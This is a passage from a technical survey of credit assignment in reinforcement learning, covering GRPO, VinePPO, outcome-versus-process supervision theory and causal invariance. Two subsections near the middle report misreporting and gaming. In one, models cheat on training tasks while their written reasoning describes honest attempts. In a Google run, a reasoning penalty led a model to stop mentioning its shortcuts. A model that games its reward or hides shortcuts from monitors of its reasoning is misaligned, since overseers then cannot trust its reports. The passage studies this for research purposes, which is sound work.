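| AlphaStar | V-trace and UPGO | TD(λ) | None | No |

A more recent program shows that long games with hidden information don't always need such elaborate training. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with a plain policy-gradient method and a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Training only on the actions with the highest estimated advantages halved the computation for each round, which suggests that much of the experience left out would have added little.

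Search can also help in games with hidden information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which combines self-play training with search during play. Ataraxos beat the most decorated human player of Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identities of each other's pieces.

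## Uniform credit in language-model training

Many developers now train language models to reason by using the same credit rule as AlphaGo's policy training. The model writes a complete answer, a program checks whether the result is right, and every token in the answer gets the same credit. Like AlphaGo, the model first learns from human examples, so it can usually solve some of the problems before this training begins. But an answer can have far more tokens than a game of Go has moves.

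### Group relative policy optimization

A widely used method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, an earlier project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO is a variant of PPO that does without the value network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that network needs 112 GB of memory, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) report in *VinePPO*. GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead:

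1. The model writes G answers to one question.
2. A program scores each answer, for example with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes every token in answer i more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in the right answer gets +1.73, including the opening words, any detours and the final number.

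The group average estimates the starting value, which here is the model's chance of solving the question. GRPO therefore has a baseline, but it is the same for every token. By contrast, the value network in AlphaGo's second training pass gave a new prediction for each position.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation so that they don't divide by zero.) This happens often when a question is hard:

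| Chance that an answer is right | Identical rewards in a group of 4 | In a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 85.1% |

The figures are the same for easy questions that the model gets wrong 10% or 1% of the time. DAPO, a later variant, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *TAMTRL*).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving larger advantages to groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If four of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1, but if only one is right, it gets +2.65. Without the division, the two advantages would be 0.5 and 0.875, a ratio of 1.75 instead of 2.65.

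GRPO also limits how far training moves the model. Like PPO, it compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. If the limit is 20%, raising the probability of a token with positive credit by more than 20% doesn't increase the training objective any further. The original version of GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model.

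The original formula averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers, so the longer a wrong answer is, the smaller the penalty on each token. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 contributes a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, and a tenth of that if it has 10,000. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now average over all the group's tokens together, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its answer.

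### DeepSeek-R1 and longer episodes

Zhang credits DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in 2025, with showing that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematical problems produces models that reason at length before they answer. Checking the final answers was enough, without a separate model to judge the quality of the reasoning. On the 2025 AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per answer.

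An answer of 23,000 tokens has over 150 times as many actions as a typical game of Go, but the noise depends on how uncertain each choice was as well as on the number of choices. In the two-action version of REINFORCE, a choice that the agent makes with probability p adds noise in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.01 for a choice that is 99% certain. Many tokens are nearly forced, such as the end of a long word or a number copied from the line above, so the answer contains far fewer than 23,000 real decisions. This is probably one reason uniform credit works as well as it does.

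Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter episodes, but expects it to become less informative for agents that use tools. Such an agent takes 10 to over 100 turns, and in each one it writes a response and then receives the result of its action. In one setup for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins the task, uniform credit penalizes the dozens of correct actions that follow as much as the mistake.

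In the group of four, the wrong call and each of the 63 other turns would get −0.58. The good turns would recover on average, because they also occur in successful episodes. But averaging takes many episodes, and long episodes use many tokens. Running as many episodes as AlphaGo's policy training used, at 131,000 tokens each, would take about 168 billion tokens. An agent in the middle of a repair also sees files and error messages that it may never see again, so it gets fewer chances to correct a mistaken penalty in the same situation.

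### Restarting from intermediate points

When a language model reasons without tools, the state is just the text so far. A program can return to any point in an answer by feeding that text back to the model. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this to measure how much each reasoning step changes the chance of success. Their method, VinePPO, replaces PPO's value network with fresh attempts:

1. The model writes an answer, and the program divides it into reasoning steps.
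2. From the start of each step, the model writes K new endings, usually nine.
3. The share of these endings that reach the right answer is the estimated value at that point.
4. Each step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it, and all tokens in the step get this number.

Suppose three of nine endings sampled from just before a step succeed, and eight of nine sampled from just after it succeed. The step gets a credit of 5/9, or about +0.56. If eight of nine still succeed after the next step, that step gets 0, even if the final answer is right. GRPO would give both steps the same credit.

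The estimates are unbiased for any number of endings, but they are noisy. If a step leaves the model's chance of success at one half, the variance of the step's credit is 2 × 0.25/9, or about 0.056. If the credit were the final result minus the true value, the variance would be 0.25. Training only on the original answer avoids giving uniform credit to the steps in the extra endings.

The experiments trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Every method trained on 64 answers per question, not counting VinePPO's extra endings. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy with both models on both sets, ahead of PPO and several methods that give all tokens equal weight, including GRPO. It also had higher test accuracy than the others at the same training accuracy, so its advantage didn't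 come only from fitting the training questions more closely.

| Model size | Time per training step, compared with PPO | Steps to match PPO's best accuracy | Total time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | Up to 5 times as long | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| 7 billion | Up to 2 times as long | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

These times compare VinePPO with PPO. GRPO does not run or train a value network, so VinePPO could save less time relative to GRPO.

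Kazemnejad and colleagues also examined why PPO did worse. Its value network looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in results. To test it further, they took a partial answer, sampled five possible next steps, and used 256 new endings to estimate the true value of each. For most of training, the value network ranked the best step first about as often as chance. Credit assignment requires telling good steps from bad ones, and a value network can fail at this even when it is good at telling easy problems from hard ones.

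This could explain why GRPO loses so little by dropping the value network. Value networks can still help with reasoning, though. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, PPO beat GRPO after they trained the value network in advance and stopped the trace parameter λ from cutting off the final reward.

VinePPO needs much more computation as answers get longer. For an answer with 10 steps, nine endings per step makes 90 endings. Each covers about half the answer on average, so together they are about as long as 45 complete answers. With 100 steps, they are about as long as 450 complete answers, or about 10 million extra tokens for a 23,000-token answer. Dividing the answer into fewer, longer steps would reduce the computation but make the credit less precise.

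Agents add another obstacle, because feeding an agent its earlier text does not restore the websites or files it was working with. Zhang therefore distinguishes restoring the text from restoring the environment. Zhang also warns that even restoring the text can add noise, because the model's internal computation may not resume exactly as before.

### Credit for each turn

Researchers have proposed many ways to give each part of an agent's work its own credit. Zhang's survey counts 56 new credit-assignment methods for language models up to July 2026. Of these, 21 deal only with reasoning, and the other 35 deal at least partly with agents. The survey does not rank the methods because their experiments are too different to compare.

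Wang and colleagues studied models that read documents too long to process at once. The model reads one chunk at a time and rewrites a short memory after each. At the end, it answers a question using only the memory. One bad update can erase the fact needed for the answer, and uniform credit then penalizes the good updates too.

The TAMTRL method scores each memory update by running the same model a second time on a chunk that contains only the passages relevant to the question. The score is the average probability of the original memory's tokens in this second run, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A memory full of irrelevant details should get a low score. Scoring an update takes one pass through the model, which is much less computation than generating new endings.

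The program multiplies this score by the final result, so a turn's reward is its score if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. It then computes advantages as GRPO does, but over all turns of all answers to a question. Suppose there are two answers with two turns each:

| Turn | Score | Final result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, turn 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | +1.63 |
| Answer 1, turn 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
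| Answer 2, turn 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Answer 2, turn 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |

TAMTRL separates the good turn from the weak one only in the successful answer. So it would not help with Zhang's example of the wrong tool call, where the task fails but the good turns should not be penalized. Wang and colleagues chose this design to keep the scores from conflicting with the goal of answering correctly.

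TAMTRL beat the comparison methods on seven long-document benchmarks, with models of 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. It needs training documents with the relevant passages marked. The score also measures how well an update agrees with the second run, which only roughly indicates how much the update changed the chance of a right answer.

### When the final result is enough

Finer credit might help for two reasons. Feedback on each step might contain information that final results lack, or the final results might contain enough information and GRPO might make poor use of it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue for the second explanation. They compare process supervision, which gives a reward for every step, with outcome supervision, which gives only the total. Their main theorem concerns learning from recorded episodes and makes three assumptions:

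- The total is the sum of the step rewards, and each step reward depends only on the state and action at that step.
- The true rule for step rewards belongs to a known set of candidates, R.
- The records contain enough examples of each action, in each state, that a good policy would need.

The method is ordinary regression. The program looks for the rule whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals, then uses it to fill in the missing rewards. If episodes with a left turn at step 3 score 0.2 more than otherwise similar episodes with a right turn, the rule will credit the left turn with the extra 0.2.

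For totals between 0 and 1, they prove that the error in estimating how well any policy would do is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √[C × ln(|R|/δ) / n].

H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded episodes, and |R| is the number of candidate rules. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in some state and how often the records contain that action in that state.

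The result matters largely because C can stay small as episodes get longer. Suppose an episode has ten steps with two choices each, the choices don't affect later states, and the recorded choices were made at random. A policy that always turns left does so at each step twice as often as the random policy did, so C = 2. Only about one recorded episode in 1,024 has a left turn at every step. The obvious analysis of final results compares whole episodes, so it would use 1,024 in place of C. With 100 steps, C would still be 2, but the whole-episode ratio would be about 10³⁰.

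*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that, under similar assumptions, seeing only the total reward makes learning harder by exactly one factor of H, and no algorithm can avoid this. The proof uses a problem with only two actions and no randomness in what happens next, so the added difficulty comes entirely from combining many rewards into one number.

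Neither result shows that uniform credit is good enough, because both methods first work out the reward for each step, which GRPO never does. Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision works better in practice, the algorithms are the likely cause.

They also support VinePPO's way of measuring credit, proving that the advantage under any policy can serve as an ideal step reward, while the value after each step can lead to worse policies. A step that leaves the chance of success unchanged at 0.9 has an advantage of 0 but a value of 0.9, so a model rewarded with the value at every step could raise its total reward just by adding steps.

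Language models probably do not meet the coverage assumption. Their state is the whole text so far, so two different answers never pass through the same state after they diverge. The records therefore have to cover an entire answer to cover its last token, and the difference between 2 and 1,024 disappears. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) analyses long chains of steps that an inspector checks only at the end. Coverage of these chains worsens exponentially with their length, so the problem falls outside the conditions of Jia and colleagues. Training that keeps a model close to its starting policy limits this problem, because most of the new model's answers will then resemble the old one's.

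The first assumption can fail too. In many tasks, the result is not a sum, because a single error ruins it. Ren and Xie studied this case by multiplying step rewards of 0 or 1 instead of adding them. They proved that learning from recorded results may then take a number of episodes proportional to 2ᴴ, even when C is small and nothing is random. The problem is like guessing the combination of a lock that opens only when every digit is right, because you can't tell from a failed attempt which digits were wrong. Ten steps give about a thousand combinations, and thirty give about a billion.

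A mathematical proof resembles such a lock, since one false step invalidates it. But the bound describes the worst case, and a trained language model doesn't start by guessing. If it gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, it completes the proof 37% of the time and has many successes to learn from. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. Whether rewarding only the final result is enough may therefore depend heavily on how good the model already is.

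All of this assumes that the records already exist. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to gather their own experience. It again assumes that the result is a sum and that the sets of candidate rules for rewards and values are rich enough. It also assumes that some fixed collection of data could cover everything the agent's possible policies might do. The number of episodes needed then grows roughly with H³, so learning from final results remains practical.

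Without good coverage, learning from only the total reward can be hard even when episodes are short. Chen and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which the agent knows in advance how its actions change the state, but the reward depends on d unknown numbers. To reach a given accuracy, the agent needs at most about d² episodes if it gets feedback on each step, but exponentially many in d if it sees only the total.

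They also found that the two-stage approach, which works for recorded data, can fail when the agent has to explore. An agent that first fits step rewards and then explores as if they were right can get stuck, because errors in those rewards may lead it away from the experience that would correct them. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and values together.

### Reinforcing text that did no work

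When a right answer contains detours, pointless checks or errors that the model later corrected, GRPO reinforces them too. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how each step changed the chance of success on a sample of MATH problems, and most steps changed it little or not at all. In one of their examples, a single step contained the key insight, after which the model always reached the right answer. GRPO would have given the later steps just as much credit as that one.

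This measures how much text gets unearned credit, not how much extra filler the model learns to write. Credit for filler that has no effect should cancel out over many answers, as it does for irrelevant moves in a game, though some will remain by chance.

Some of the text may also become more useful during training. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a model must learn to reason about individual steps, even though its reward depends only on the final outcome. The argument counts information in bits, where one bit settles an even yes-or-no question. The information about the steps in the model's reasoning is at least

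(uncertainty before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to the model's errors) − (uncertainty that remains once the correctness of every step is known).

Suppose the outcome has even odds before any reasoning, the model ends up wrong 5% of the time, and the correctness of the steps fully determines the outcome. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0 = 0.71 bits about the steps. If a shortcut in the question allowed 95% accuracy before any reasoning, the starting uncertainty would be 0.29 bits and the minimum would fall to 0. The model could still earn its reward, but its written reasoning might be irrelevant.

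Reasoning can even misdescribe what the model does. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports training runs in which open models learned to cheat on their tasks. When training included a KL penalty, the models cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. The penalty may have discouraged changes to the reasoning, while the models may have needed to change only their final solutions to earn the reward. Uniform credit would then reinforce the honest-sounding reasoning along with the cheating.

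### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Developers might try to solve this by penalizing any reasoning that mentions a shortcut. Suppose a correct-looking result earns 1 point, and mentioning a shortcut loses 1 point. The model writes four answers. Two are honest attempts that fail and earn 0. One takes a shortcut and says so, earning 1 − 1 = 0. The last takes the same shortcut without mentioning it and earns 1. The rewards are again 0, 0, 0 and 1, so GRPO gives every token of the last answer +1.73 and every token of the other three −0.58, penalizing the honest attempts as much as the admitted shortcut.

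In a small training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was not part of any production model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

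The shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. Features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, from 100 to 126, the number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. In that case, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used far fewer of the telltale words.

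Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training, which suggests that the direct penalty caused the decline and that rewarding the result alone would not have.

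## When an action's effect depends on context

Proximity discounting and uniform credit both average an action's results over all situations that look the same to the agent. This works if the action has the same effect in each situation, or if the agent keeps meeting the situations in the same proportions. Otherwise, the agent can learn a habit that fails even if it calculates every average correctly.

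### Causal invariance

Psychologists who study causal learning call a cause invariant if it works the same way in every context. *Causal invariance as a tacit aspiration* (Park, McGillivray and colleagues, 2022) uses "context" to mean the background causes of an outcome, which may be more common in one place than in another. For an agent, causal invariance is the degree to which an action has the same effect on reward in every context where the agent takes it.

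Working the same way doesn't always mean changing the outcome by the same amount. Liljeholm and Cheng (2007), in *When Is a Cause the "Same"?*, give the example of an allergy medicine that may cause headaches. In one group of patients, two-thirds have a headache before taking it and eleven-twelfths have one afterwards. In another group, nobody has a headache before and three-quarters have one afterwards. The increase is 25 percentage points in the first group and 75 in the second, but in both groups the medicine gives a headache to three-quarters of the people who would not otherwise have had one. Liljeholm and Cheng call this share the causal power:

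power = [P(headache with medicine) − P(headache without)] / [1 − P(headache without)]

They showed 50 students the results of two studies, one of medicine A alone and one of medicines A and B together, and asked whether B causes headaches. When the causal power was the same in both studies, 18 of 25 students said no. When the increase in percentage points was the same but the power differed, only 5 of 25 said no. The students seemed to expect A's causal power to stay the same. Barberia, Baetu and colleagues (2014) disputed this in a reply titled "Incoherent generalization across contexts", and both experiments in *What Is Transferred in Causal Generalization Across Contexts?* (2018) found that people carried over the increase in percentage points.

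If a cause's effect varies with context, one remedy is to describe the cause differently. In an example from Park and colleagues, someone believes that fibre protects against high blood sugar, then finds that whole fruit helps but juice with the same amount of fibre doesn't. The cause is better described as intact cell walls, which slow the absorption of sugar.

In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020), Zhang, Lyle and colleagues looked for descriptions of a state that stay valid across environments that look different but work the same way, such as a room under different lighting. Under their assumptions, an agent can ignore everything except the variables that affect the reward, directly or through later steps. In CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, the reward depends on position and angle, but the agent also needs the velocities because they determine the next position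 and angle.

Their result requires each observation to reveal the underlying state. If two states look identical but have different values, the agent can't recover the difference from its observations. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually discuss such problems in terms of partial observability (the agent can't observe something that matters), confounding (something hidden affects both the choice of action and the reward) or changing environments, rather than "causal invariance".

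### A hidden context

Suppose an agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing earns +1 in a favourable context and −1 otherwise, while leaving it alone earns 0. The context is favourable 80% of the time, but the agent can't observe it.

| Favourable contexts | Always press | Never press | See the context and press only when it is favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
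| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | +0.3 |

Under both credit rules, the agent learns to press every time. If it starts out pressing with probability 1/2, the average update to the score for pressing under uniform credit is 0.25 × 0.6 = +0.15. If the reward arrives ten steps later and γ is 0.9, discounting by closeness in time shrinks the update to about +0.05, which still favours pressing. The agent ends up with an average reward of 0.6.

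If the favourable context later occurs only 30% of the time, the same habit loses 0.4 points per press. Both rules correctly estimated that pressing was worth 0.6 points on average, but that average combined effects of +1 and −1 in proportions that later changed.

More data from the original environment would only measure the 0.6 more precisely.

A better baseline would speed up learning but lead to the same habit. Suppose the baseline can depend on the context during training, although the policy can't. While the agent still presses half the time, the baseline is +0.5 in the favourable context and −0.5 in the other, instead of 0.3 in both. The average update stays at +0.15, but its variance falls from 0.08 to 0.04. AlphaStar's value function used the opponent's information in this way. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the value function can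 use any signal that depends on the hidden state without biasing the policy gradient. However, *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) explains that a value function given only the true state generally biases the gradient, and that adding the policy's own memory is enough to fix this.

Memory helps if past results give clues about the present context. If the context is redrawn before every press and the past gives no clues, no agent can average more than 0.6 points per press. But if the context stays the same for ten opportunities, the agent can press once, continue if it wins and stop if it loses. This policy averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 points, compared with 6 for pressing every time. If the probability of the favourable context falls to 30%, the policy still earns 2.3 points on average, while pressing every time loses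 4. Both credit rules can learn the policy once the agent remembers its last result, because pressing again after a loss always loses.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea in four small environments, including a version of blackjack in which the deck was rich in either high or low cards. In each episode, a hidden variable with two possible values determined the best behaviour.

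| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO, without memory | 74.7 |
| PPO told the hidden variable | 98.6 |
| PPO that infers it from the episode so far | 98.7 |

An agent that has to infer the variable should not beat one that knows it, so the difference of 0.1 is probably noise. Inferring the variable was also easier than it would have been from the noisy hints alone. In the hardest environment, each of the 12 hints was right 55% of the time, so a majority vote would be right only about 63% of the time. The researchers report 100% accuracy, so their classifier must also have used other information, most likely the rewards.

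An agent could learn from a causal model that the context lasts for ten presses, and therefore that a test press is worthwhile, though the model alone would not reveal the context.

### Effects that depend on later actions

An action's effect can also vary when the agent sees everything relevant, because the effect can depend on what the agent does later. In the key-and-door task, the key's value rises from 0.5 points to 1 as the agent learns to try the door every time.

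Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculated a similar change in a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. An agent near the door without the key has to turn back to get it. Turning back is worth 0.038 points if the agent chooses the best action only half the time from then on, and 0.759 if it does so 90% of the time.

Low credit for the key is therefore correct early in training, but it can keep the agent from practising at the door, as in the earlier choice between the key and an apple. This can happen even without discounting. If the apple is worth 0.6 points, the agent should prefer it until it tries the door more than 60% of the time.

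If the agent makes each choice with probability 1/2, the average update to the score for trying the door is 0.5 × 0.25 = +0.125, and the average update to the score for taking the key is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.025. The agent learns to use the door five times as fast as it learns to leave the key, so it will probably recover. If the apple is worth 0.9 points, the average update for the key is −0.1 instead, and the agent prefers the apple for much longer.

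More data helps only if it comes from the current policy. Old episodes show what the key was worth to an agent that often ignored the door. The baseline also has to be updated as the policy changes, since a value learned from those episodes is too low. Even an accurate baseline only measures the key's value under the current policy.

Extra memory helps little in Key-to-Door, because the agent already knows whether it has the key. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) estimates that the task needs only a short memory but requires assigning credit across the whole episode.

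A causal model helps most in this case. An agent that has a model of what the key does can calculate how valuable the key would be if the agent acted better at the door, even before it has learned to do so. Tree search does this when it finds a good continuation that the current policy would usually miss.

Any measurement of an action's credit therefore has to specify what the agent does afterwards. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare a language-model agent's action with an alternative by returning to the same point and having a frozen copy of the policy finish both attempts. They update the frozen copy after each batch of training, so the credit for the same action can change.

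### Environments and opponents that change

When the environment changes, old data can be worse than no data. Suppose the agent has pressed the button 1,000 times at an average of 0.6 points, and then the average falls to −0.4. If it weights all past results equally, its estimate takes another 1,500 presses to fall to zero, and the agent loses 600 points over those presses. Giving recent results more weight makes the estimate adjust faster but also makes it noisier.

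Policy-gradient methods don't have to average over the whole past, but they also have trouble breaking a strong habit. An agent that presses 99% of the time rarely tries the alternative, so its average update is about 25 times smaller than if it pressed half the time. A baseline that adapts quickly doesn't solve this. Once the baseline reaches −0.4 points, a typical press gets almost no blame, so the agent must keep exploring and sometimes leave the button alone to learn that this is better.

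Memory can help the agent recognize that something has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes an agent that tracks the probability of each possible environment as well as each possible state. A causal model can limit how much the agent has to relearn. If the agent knows that the button works only in the favourable context, and learns that this context now occurs 30% of the time, it can calculate the button's new average effect at once. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) found that, among models of one cause and one effect, a model with the correct causal direction adapts much faster when the change is to the cause.

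da Costa Cunha and colleagues measured how badly a change can hurt an agent that relies on the wrong signals. They added eight extra inputs to CartPole that hinted at the best action during training, then replaced them with noise. Standard PPO's score fell from 416 to 15. An agent that never received the extra inputs scored 500 both times. This shows the value of knowing which inputs matter, but not how to find them, because the researchers removed the misleading inputs by hand. Training scores might not have revealed the problem either. In a version with a heavier pole, the agent with the hints scored 490 in training, compared with 346 for the agent without them.

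An agent's own habits can also create misleading signals. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In the paper's corridor example, the agent normally starts near the key and picks it up before walking to the door, so it can learn that being near the door means it has the key, and stop checking. If it then starts an episode near the door without the key, it walks to the door anyway and gets no reward for reaching it.

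A baseline can help here. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it is next to the door. Suau calculated that moving towards the door from there is worth 1 point with the key and 0 without it. If training uses these numbers directly, nothing discourages the agent from moving to the door without the key. Subtracting a baseline of 0.695, which depends only on location, changes the credit to +0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it helps when training uses limited batches of data, in which the rarer case may hardly appear.

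Suau trained agents with and without the baseline in three small environments and then forced them off their usual routes. The agents trained with the baseline did better than the others, which did poorly. This benefit disappeared in the corridor when the program normalized the advantages in each batch, as most implementations of PPO do. Larger batches helped agents without the baseline in two of the three environments. Suau chose environments designed to expose policy confounding and warns that the results may not extend to more complex ones.

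Opponents are harder to deal with because they can respond to the agent. If an opponent controls the context and notices that the agent always presses, it can make the context unfavourable every time. The agent then loses 1 point per press, however well the habit worked before. The agent can't learn about this risk from data on a single opponent, which is one reason AlphaGo trained against a varied pool. A causal model of the opponent would have to include how the opponent reacts to the agent's policy.

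### When records leave the sign of credit unknown

When an agent can't see the context, learning from someone else's records is riskier than learning from its own actions. Suppose the context is favourable 30% of the time, and an operator who can see it presses the button only then. Every recorded press earns +1. An agent that copies the action with the highest average recorded reward will press every time and lose an average of 0.4 points per press.

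The error comes from using the wrong proportions of contexts. For a context u, the two averages are:

- **Recorded average:** the sum of E[reward | press, u] × P(u | press)
- **Average if the agent presses every time:** the sum of E[reward | press, u] × P(u)

Every recorded press happened in a favourable context, but the agent will meet that context only 30% of the time.

Zhang proved that such records are sometimes not enough to tell even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. In the proof, a hidden fair coin determined the recorded action. The table shows the rewards in the two possible worlds, including those for combinations of coin result and action that never occurred.

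| | Action 1, coin 1 (recorded) | Action 0, coin 0 (recorded) | Action 1, coin 0 (never tried) | Action 0, coin 1 (never tried) | Effect of choosing action 1 instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| World B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The recorded columns are identical, so neither more records nor a better baseline would help. Even adding the coin to the records would not be enough, because they still wouldn't show what happens when the action and the coin differ.

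The agent could tell the two worlds apart by choosing its actions at random. The action and the coin would then differ half the time, and half of those episodes would fail, so the agent would see its first failure in four episodes on average. A failure after action 0 means world A, and a failure after action 1 means world B. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue more generally that confounding calls for expert knowledge or a different kind of data, and that more of the same data can't replace either.

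If no experiment is possible, a record of something related to the hidden factor can help. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues simulated decisions about medical doses, prices and advertising, where the recorded choices depended on a biased estimate of a hidden quantity. Policies that also used a noisy but unbiased measurement of that quantity earned an average of 0.71, compared with 0.43 for policies without it.

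Some methods for language-model agents group steps that look the same and credit each action by comparing it with the rest of the group. *RELACE* (2026) points out that steps with the same observed state can have different hidden states. For example, two coding agents might see the same error message while working with different versions of a file, so a difference in their results may not come from their next actions.

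Zhang also proves that two attempts can be compared fairly if the complete state is restored before each action and both attempts then continue under the same conditions. Meng and colleagues therefore restore the hidden state of the agent's search tools as well as its text. They checked the resulting credit in a small artificial environment where they could calculate every action's exact contribution. On a scale from −1 to 1, a trained predictor had a typical error of 0.116, and correcting it with replays of some decisions reduced the error to 0.067.

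Restoring the state does not remove the randomness in what follows. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) ran two independent sets of replays for 172 decisions in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Each set used 16 continuations of the original action and 16 of each of four alternatives. The two sets' credit estimates had a correlation of 0.74, but their rankings of the decisions had a correlation of only 0.33. Rankings within a single episode agreed better, with a median correlation of 0.6 where it could be calculated. These experiments measured errors in credit directly, but neither changed the environment to see how those errors grew.

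### Why coping with many changes requires a causal model

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. They mean that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions, even if the agent doesn't store it in a recognizable form.

The button example shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose an agent always makes the best choice when we tell it how we have changed the environment. We leave the context alone with probability q and make it unfavourable otherwise, so it is favourable with probability 0.8q. Pressing is worthwhile only if this probability is above 0.5, so the agent starts pressing when q rises above 0.625. An observer who knows the rewards but not the original probability can calculate that probability as 0.5 / 0.625 =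 0.8.

The general proof uses many such switching points to recover the causes of the reward, the links between them and their probabilities. It makes these assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine the reward.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent copes with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't see, and with random mixtures of those changes.
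- The observer knows how the reward depends on the decision and the environment.

The result holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions, with exceptions where the probabilities happen to balance exactly. Even if the agent's average reward falls slightly short of the best possible, an observer can recover an approximate model, though weak causal links may be missing.

The first assumption excludes the key-and-door task, because taking the key changes what happens at the door. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, including agents that see only part of it. But *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), which studies agents that can pursue many different goals, notes that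 if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy does not depend on how the states change, so an observer cannot learn about those changes from the agent's decisions.

These theorems describe what a robust agent must know, but they don't show that training with either credit rule will teach it. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data doesn't determine one, as with the two worlds above.

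An agent that faces only a few kinds of change can also manage with much less. The agent that makes one test press and stops if it loses does better than one that never presses, as long as the favourable context occurs more than one time in eleven. It can cope with a fall in that frequency from 80% to 30% without knowing either number, but only because the context stays the same for ten presses. If the context changed after every press, the agent couldn't use one result to predict the next and would need a different policy.

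## When several tasks share a reward or a network

Having several tasks complicates credit assignment in two ways. An agent may pursue several goals at once and receive one combined reward, so the reward doesn't show which goal it came from. Or a single neural network may train on many tasks in turn, so learning one task changes how it behaves on the others.

### One reward for several tasks

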